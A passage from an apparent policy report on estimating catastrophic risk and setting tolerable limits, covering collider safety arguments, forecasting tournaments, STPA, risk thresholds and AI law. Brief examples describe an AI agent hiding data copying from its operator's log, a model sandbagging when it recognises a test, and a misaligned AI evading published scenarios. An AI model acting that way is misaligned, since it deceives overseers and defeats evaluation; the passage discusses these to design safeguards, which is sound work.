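where the bar means "given". Say the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance of happening if it is. The first half of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second half is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, which is 100 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total, while an independent check of the argument could change it a lot.

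The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the report had said 10%, the same assumptions would give 9.99%. Doubt about an argument may lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion.

To judge how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As for calculations, hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues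 also cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as top journals. Assuming a one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is therefore not especially pessimistic.

However, these rates include many errors that would leave a paper's main conclusion standing. An analyst who counts every error as a flaw should therefore assume a lower risk of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X | not A). This risk is also the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that there is usually very little to base it on. The formula gives a good reason not to take "one in a billion" at face value, but it is a poor basis for choosing any particular replacement.

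Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Someone who thinks the paper's method has a 90% chance of being wrong should still put the risk in the example above at about one in 90 million, 11 times the reported figure.

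### Two colliders

Particle physicists have produced some of the most detailed arguments that a catastrophe will not happen. In 1999, people began to ask whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together, could destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says that the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had helped to cause the alarm by discussing a disaster scenario in a magazine, although he called it "not plausible".

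The scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks. A dangerous strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that this would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough, they would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. They also noted that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon.

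Physicists also used such evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. A group at the European laboratory CERN used the rate of supernovae, because a strangelet that fell into a star would cause a similar explosion. It concluded that the risk over RHIC's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million. The Brookhaven group's limits, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

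Kent (2003) objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that these limits were not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 risk means 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But his group had misread its own result when it wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at the group's limit, a run that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

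The Brookhaven group had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their report, they described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they withdrew them. In the revised version, they rested their case on theory instead of the limits and declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent complained that the government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original report, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in 2003.

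The limits were also less firm than they looked. The Brookhaven figures correspond to a risk at which the Moon would have suffered one fatal strangelet on average, but would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Ruling out a risk with the usual 95% confidence requires an average of three, which makes the limits three times as high. Kent added a note about this in 2015, in which he also corrected his published paper for doubling Brookhaven's most pessimistic figure.

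None of this means the collider is dangerous. Kent stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate and that the true risk might be zero. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), which is critical of the safety reports, likewise warns against inferring a high risk from their flaws. Jaffe and colleagues replied that anyone can defeat the evidence by making arbitrary assumptions about physics. To dismiss the evidence from the Moon, for example, a critic must assume that strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the colliding pair. They added that such assumptions do not make dangerous strangelets more likely. The reply is fair, but it makes the safety case depend entirely on the theory, and they gave no probability that the theory was wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*,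 Kent had noted that scientists ordinarily ignore ideas with a 1% chance of being right, while even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's calculation. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. This was the kind of error the formula allows for, but after correcting it they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

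CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. In 2003, a CERN report said that such black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had detected. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

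In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still used Hawking radiation but added arguments that would hold without it, contrary to Johnson's claim that CERN then stopped relying on it. They calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. Cosmic rays produce fast-moving particles that might fly straight through the planet, whereas particles from the LHC could be slow enough to stay. They answered that even fast-moving black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun if they were electrically charged, and that neutral ones would stop inside very dense stars, which have survived. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

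Ord and colleagues liked this layered approach because if one argument fails, the next partly makes up for it. But the layers help much less if all the arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption about physics, as with safeguards that share a weakness.

They also calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They found no argument for a figure that low and called for further analysis. I think the cosmic-ray evidence supplies part of one, at least for dangers that nobody has listed, since the same collisions have already happened in nature, whatever they might produce.

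That evidence is weaker for any danger that depends on slow-moving particles, which is why the black hole argument needed the extra steps.

Few outsiders could check these arguments. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, including John Ellis, who later called the outcome of such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson takes the remark as a possible sign that the reviewers were working towards a predetermined result, but Ellis may only have meant that the cosmic-ray argument settles the matter every time. To guard against bias, Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another argue that it is real, with repeated rounds of criticism between them.

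### Expert forecasts and their record

Advanced AI has no natural precedent, so there is no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Estimates of AI catastrophe therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, as do Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models.

The largest structured attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Between June and October 2022, 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. They worked alone, then in teams, and then in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers paid them for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-term questions they rewarded participants for predicting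 other forecasters' answers.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups, even though both had incentives to persuade and to listen.

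Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of AI extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or a good record of personal judgement. They think forecasts of AI extinction have none of these. A good record on everyday questions doesn't help much, because scoring can barely detect mistakes about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and none happens, the true probability could be 1%, which would produce that result 37% of the time, or 0.01%, which would produce it 99% of the time.

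The wording of a question can also change estimates enormously. In a survey of the public by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have only imprecise and contested estimates from experts, and they cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also considers the worry that one could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, however improbable, and answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor,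 who doubt those probabilities. A critic could add that 1% is not a modest figure for a claim with little evidence, since many competing claims could be given 1% in the same way.

How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a loss worth $100 trillion. On average, it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%. If the loss is extinction from AI, both groups' median estimates in the tournament are above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. But if the safeguard cost 20 times as much for the same reduction in risk, it would be worth buying at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.4%, and the decision would depend on estimates that nobody can check.

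The forecasters' record on AI progress is easier to check, and it is poor. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

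These results are evidence against any low estimate that depended on slow progress. Someone who gave a low estimate because they expected safeguards to work has less reason to change it. The results measure abilities and revenue, not disasters, so they do not show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.4%.

### Writing disasters for underwriters to price

Forecasters usually answer questions about dangers that somebody has already named. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find and price new ones. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of their method is meant to move one from the last group into the middle one:

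1. Writers produce a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and in what order. They may use AI systems or war games to help.
2. Insurance underwriters, who work separately from the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts another round. It stops when a further round would cost more than it is worth.

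The loss model comes from insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes an average loss ξ, so the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. The agency adds these up across all types. Suppose underwriters price three scenarios: a $4 billion loss once in 200 years, a $50 billion loss once in 1,000 years and a $1 trillion loss once in 10,000 years. The expected losses are $20 million, $50 million and $100 million a year, for a total of $170 million. An analyst who does no organised speculation might still notice some share π of this risk. If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate is too low by 70% of $170 million, or $119 million a year.

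Carpenter and colleagues keep the story writers separate from the underwriters because a gripping story can make an event seem likely. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to give the event a probability close to zero. A good story is also useful in practice because it includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster.

The claim that speculation improves estimates depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero. If they overestimated everything fivefold, they would report $850 million a year instead of $170 million, which is further from the truth than ignoring all three stories. Adding up the losses also counts some of them twice if the stories overlap. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others. A misaligned AI system could also read the published stories and choose a method not in them.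 Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private for this reason, although that makes it harder for others to learn from them.

American terrorism insurance shows that insurers can estimate the cost of a detailed scenario that has never happened. The US Treasury asks them to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the US government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But insurers mainly estimate losses in this exercise, and for AI the probabilities are the harder part.

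So far, the support for dark speculation comes from a mathematical model, not a field test. Underwriters with relevant experience may also be hard to find. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

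### Looking for unsafe control actions

Engineers can also look for dangers without writing stories or estimating probabilities. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Chin recommends for risks with feedback loops, treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens when whoever or whatever controls a system fails to keep it within safe limits.

An STPA team needs a description of the system and of who controls what. It then takes four steps:

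1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. It draws the control structure, showing which people and machines give instructions and what feedback they receive.
3. It goes through each instruction and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop or continue it for too long.
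4. It works out what could cause each of these unsafe control actions, and turns the answers into safety requirements.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers, with a human operator who can suspend the agent. Failing to suspend it while it copies confidential data is unsafe, and suspending it halfway through a database repair may be unsafe too. The team assessing the risk then asks why the operator might fail to act. Perhaps the operator relies on a log that the agent writes, and the log leaves out the copying. No component has broken, so a search for broken parts could miss the problem. The team therefore requires the log to come from software the agent cannot alter.

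*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI. It provides prompts for each part of a control loop, such as the controller's decision rules, its picture of the system, its sensors and any delays, and applies them to a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The work so far covers only a simple kind of control loop, and leaves out systems with several AI agents or an AI that improves itself. The paper also leaves open whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

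The evidence from other industries is better. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) how analysts applied it to an American missile defence system. They found so many ways a missile could be launched by accident that the project needed months of changes before deployment. This shows that the method can find problems earlier reviews missed, although the account comes from its inventor. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so a team with hundreds of unsafe control actions still needs another way to decide which to fix first. It also depends on the control structure the team draws, which will leave out an AI agent's route to the internet if nobody knows about it.

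### Choosing for many futures

Robust decision making starts from the available choices instead of a forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method for cases of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Analysts need a set of strategies, a list of uncertain factors with a range for each, a computer model that links them to results, and a measure of success. They run every strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the factors. Then they look for the conditions under which a promising strategy fails, revise it and test it again.

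Suppose a city has to choose a flood wall without knowing how far the sea will rise. The table shows the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions, for three of the many possible futures.

| Strategy | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one | 25 | 50 | 110 |

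Analysts often measure "regret", which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. The low wall is ideal if the sea rises a little, but costs 110 million more than the best choice if it rises a lot. The high wall costs 70 million more than necessary if the rise is small. The expandable wall is never more than 20 million worse than the best choice, so it is the robust one. The analysts would then look for futures in which the expandable wall fails, such as one where the sea rises faster than the city can build, and might add an early-warning rule to the plan. Maximin and similar rules require them to choose by the worst case alone, but this method does not.

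In *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West*, Lempert and Groves (2010) describe using the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly in futures that combined much less rain, a sharp drop in imported water, and less rainwater soaking into the ground. Adding measures such as more efficient water use made the plan do well in more of the futures. The study shows that the method can expose weaknesses in a real plan, but it cannot show that the agency will do better than it would have with ordinary forecasts, because nobody will see how the agency would have done with those forecasts.

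Robust decision making does not require agreement on probabilities, but it still needs a model that people trust. Water engineers have one, but nobody has a comparable model of how advanced AI would change society. However many runs analysts do, they cannot test a strategy against a future the model cannot produce. A strategy that does well in 990 out of 1,000 runs looks robust, but the analysts chose the runs to cover a wide range of futures, so the ten failures do not imply a 1% chance of failure. If those ten end in extinction, the analysts still have to judge how likely they are or treat them as unacceptable whatever the odds.

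## Deciding how much catastrophic risk is tolerable

Deciding whether to accept a risk requires setting a limit, even when the risk has been estimated perfectly. Setting that limit means judging how much the benefits are worth and who should bear the danger. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used numerical limits for decades. AI has few such limits, and people disagree about whether to set any for its worst risks.

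### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this limit along with those from several other industries. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years.

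*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. A plant at the first limit meets the second only if at least 99 in 100 core accidents end without a large release. France allows only 1 in 100,000 for core damage. British regulators instead limit the risk of death to a member of the public. They consider it unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

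Regulators compare these limits with calculated risks, which may be wrong. If every reactor in the world had been exactly at the American limit, about two cores would have been damaged so far, but five have melted.

Regulators chose these numbers less rigorously than their precision suggests. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving, and a few compared costs with benefits. Most, according to Koessler and colleagues, seem to have copied other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied it to shipping. That method would work poorly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

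Governments have set some limits on risk only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan cite the dam safety law that Congress passed in 1978 after several American dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Nobody can rely on setting limits afterward when the first disaster may be irreversible.

A limit also needs a defined scope, because companies that could choose the scope themselves could split an intolerable risk into smaller risks that each fall within the limit. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the sum of the earlier limits.

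### Frequency and number of deaths

A limit on each person's risk treats a thousand separate deaths the same as one accident that kills a thousand people. Many regulators therefore add a limit on accidents with many victims, which they can draw on an F/N diagram. The diagram shows Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths (N) as the damage and yearly frequency (F) as the likelihood. The limit is a downward-sloping line, and the curve for a plant or an industry has to stay below it.

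The slope determines how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. If the limit for 10 deaths is 1 in 1,000 per year, the line is

F(N) = 1/1,000 × (10/N)ᵃ

where *a* is 1 if the limit falls in proportion to deaths and 2 if it falls with their square.

| Deaths (at least) | Yearly limit, *a* = 1 | Yearly limit, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
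| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 640 quintillion |

When *a* is 1, the line allows accidents that kill 10 to 100 people to cause the same average number of deaths per year as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000, and so on up the scale. When *a* is 2, the line allows each tenfold step up in size to cause only a tenth as many deaths as the step before. The steeper line suits people who think one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each, perhaps because a large disaster overwhelms hospitals.

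Regulators disagree widely on such limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, but 100 times too high under Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations.

For the death of all 8 billion people, even the gentler line sets a limit of about one in a trillion per year. No method can verify that an activity meets this limit. Observation would require about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe to give 95% confidence, and the universe is about 14 billion years old. Calculation can't verify it either, because the safety argument may be flawed in the ways Ord and colleagues described. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly risk given a flaw would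 have to be below about 1 in 800 million to meet the limit. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of one in a trillion for colliders has the same weakness.

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die at once. If everyone had a 1 in a million chance per year of dying in the same catastrophe, each person's risk would just meet the usual individual limit, but the risk of the catastrophe would be 800,000 times higher than the gentler line on the F/N diagram allows. Even that line treats extinction only as a very large number of deaths and leaves out the loss of all later generations.

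### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should still set risk thresholds, but mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how AI capabilities could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk, so companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

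Suppose a regulator allows a new AI model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts using a risk model estimate that a system that can find flaws in ordinary software adds 1 in 500,000, while one that can break into a power grid's controls unaided adds 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold belongs somewhere between the two, and safeguards for the stronger system must remove at least four fifths of its added risk. If the estimates are ten times too low, even the weaker system exceeds the limit.

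The main argument for this approach is that risk thresholds refer directly to harm. A company that sets capability thresholds without risk thresholds may unknowingly allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences. Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

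But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor evaluate each step of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily skew the overall estimate, but may treat that step as independent of others it is linked to.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers cannot foresee or answer for all the consequences. The law already deals with this problem by limiting which consequences count. A regulator could, for instance, count attacks that people carry out with a model but exclude the effects of job losses.

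The most serious objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on likely attackers. Koessler and colleagues accept this and conclude that, for now, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This compromise is reasonable, but it lets a company override an inconvenient result by citing the uncertainty.

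### Intolerable risks

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, put less trust in estimates and more in wide safety margins. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they propose thresholds for eight types of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. They write that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit can justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. They would let regulators weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk.

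Most of their thresholds specify a capability but not a probability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful for an attack than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They recognise that this may be too strict, because helping a novice understand a weapon adds little risk if the novice has almost no chance of getting the materials. But they prefer a strict threshold until somebody can estimate that chance reliably.

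Raman and colleagues also want developers to act well before a model becomes dangerous. If self-replication is a red line, meaning that no AI system may ever do it, the threshold should come several levels earlier. Developers that plan to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, might set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, because they cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Some thresholds should also be set as if the model had no built-in safeguards, since users can often remove or get round them. But Raman and colleagues do not want every detectable increase in ability to count as intolerable, because that would punish developers for careful testing.

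A safety margin makes sense when nobody knows where the danger begins, but its width is hard to choose. A model that is halfway to an expert's test score might add almost none of the danger an expert would, or nearly all of it. The word "absolute" is easier to defend for biological weapons than for economic disruption, which many useful technologies have caused.

### Company thresholds in units of harm

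AI companies describe their capability thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) tries to translate the thresholds into a common unit, expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, much as Murray and colleagues did. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, adds up the results across attack types, and adjusts the total for how widely the developer makes the model available. The adjustment factor is 1 for public access through an online interface, lower for tighter control, and can be higher if the developer publishes the weights.

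The analysis of cyberattacks starts from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage per year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

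These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. The result for public access is still fairly robust. It stays above $1 billion at the low end of the damage range, and also if better defences cancel all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks. But those common attacks make up 73% of the $68 billion, so the total mostly measures harm from everyday crime rather than from catastrophes.

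Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on ability, under which developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To avoid acting on one lucky result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets that condition. The test can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts.

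They say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The expected-harm calculation therefore shows why the ability matters but does not determine the threshold.

For biological attacks, the method produced no number because there are no data for any of the three quantities. The number of sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, from planning to release, but there are no attacks to check their estimates against.

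Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap. Models already do very well on questions about planning, where the main barrier is information. Few tests cover the later stages, which depend on materials and practical skill. Anthropic's trials, which come closest to covering the whole process, found that people scored 1.82 times as high with one model's help and 1.97 times as high with a later one, just short of the company's warning level of 2. A newer model was slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and a model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose, so the trend is unclear. Anterola and colleagues found no test that was hard enough for current models, validated by several organisations and broad enough to cover the whole process.

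The difficult stages offer some protection, because an attacker has to complete all of them. They offer less if there are several ways to complete each one.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit, which could apply when a model doubles the chance of a successful attack in a cautious reading of the simulations and the increase comes from the difficult stages. Even if the missing data were available, a limit on this ratio would not limit expected harm, because doubling a chance of one in a billion adds far less danger than doubling a chance of 1 in 100. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

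### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to address catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote that both laws define it as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident, so the $68 billion a year from many separate cyberattacks would not count as one catastrophe.

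These definitions set how severe a catastrophe must be but not how likely it is allowed to be, so on an F/N diagram they would fix a point on the horizontal axis but not the height of the line. SB 53 leaves developers to set that limit, and penalises them for breaking their own safety frameworks but not for missing a common standard. The figure of 50 deaths is also far below the death toll of the pandemics that many company thresholds are designed around, so a model could stay under such a threshold and still pose a risk that counts as catastrophic under the law.

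The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely and affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a death toll or a sum of money. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The accompanying code of practice describes how developers should manage the risk. An early draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, called for developers to state when they would stop because they could not keep risk below an unacceptable level. Like the draft, the final version of July 2025 leaves developers to set and justify that level.

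### Guarantees and probabilities

People disagree mainly about what kind of limit to set on catastrophic risk. Some want to prohibit it absolutely, others want to set a maximum probability, and others would accept more risk in return for greater benefits. Kaplan and Garrick belonged to the last group because they thought people accept an option as a whole, rather than its risk in isolation.

Touzet and colleagues argue for a mixture of prohibition and probability. They think some harms are so severe that the probability "must be zero", and they point to the guarantees that other industries require alongside their estimates:

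- Nuclear engineers must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.
- An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is.
- Banks estimate the probability of losses, but regulators also test whether they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession.
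- The US Navy certifies its submarines on evidence that others can check, such as proof that the hull withstands a given pressure. It does not accept probability estimates for certification, although analysts use them for new hazards such as battery fires.

Cybersecurity, the fifth industry, fits the pattern less well. Its analysts often score software flaws by severity and largely ignore the chance that someone will exploit them, but a severity score does not guarantee anything.

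The guarantees in the other four industries show that a system can survive certain accidents if the assumptions behind the test are correct, but they do not bring the probability of disaster to zero either. A reactor may pass every required test and still melt down after a tsunami higher than its designers assumed. These examples support requiring AI developers to prove that their systems can survive specific failures, which is a weaker demand than zero risk.

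Even the weaker demand is hard to meet. Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can list every credible accident for a system with so many uses, that AI models sometimes get around rules, and that developers cannot safely test a real loss of control. They call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

Prohibitions are easier to enforce when they apply to actions instead of outcomes. A company can obey a rule against training a model on certain data, and an inspector can check that it did. Nobody can check whether a company has kept the chance of extinction at zero, or below one in a trillion. But banning an action reduces risk only if the action has been correctly judged dangerous, and other actions may still lead to the same disaster.

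### Growth against extinction

Economists who weigh a technology's benefits against the risk of catastrophe reach very different conclusions about how much risk is tolerable. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, Jones finds that the gains can be worth a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, welfare has a ceiling, and the tolerable risk is much smaller.

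Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, carry out a similar exercise for AI that takes over the economy. Suppose W₀ is total welfare without such AI, W₁ is total welfare if the AI works as people hope, and extinction counts as zero. Society should be indifferent when the probability of extinction, *p*, satisfies

(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, or p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The table shows the result if AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and future welfare loses 3% of its weight each year. A higher coefficient of risk aversion means extra consumption loses value faster.

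| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest tolerable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
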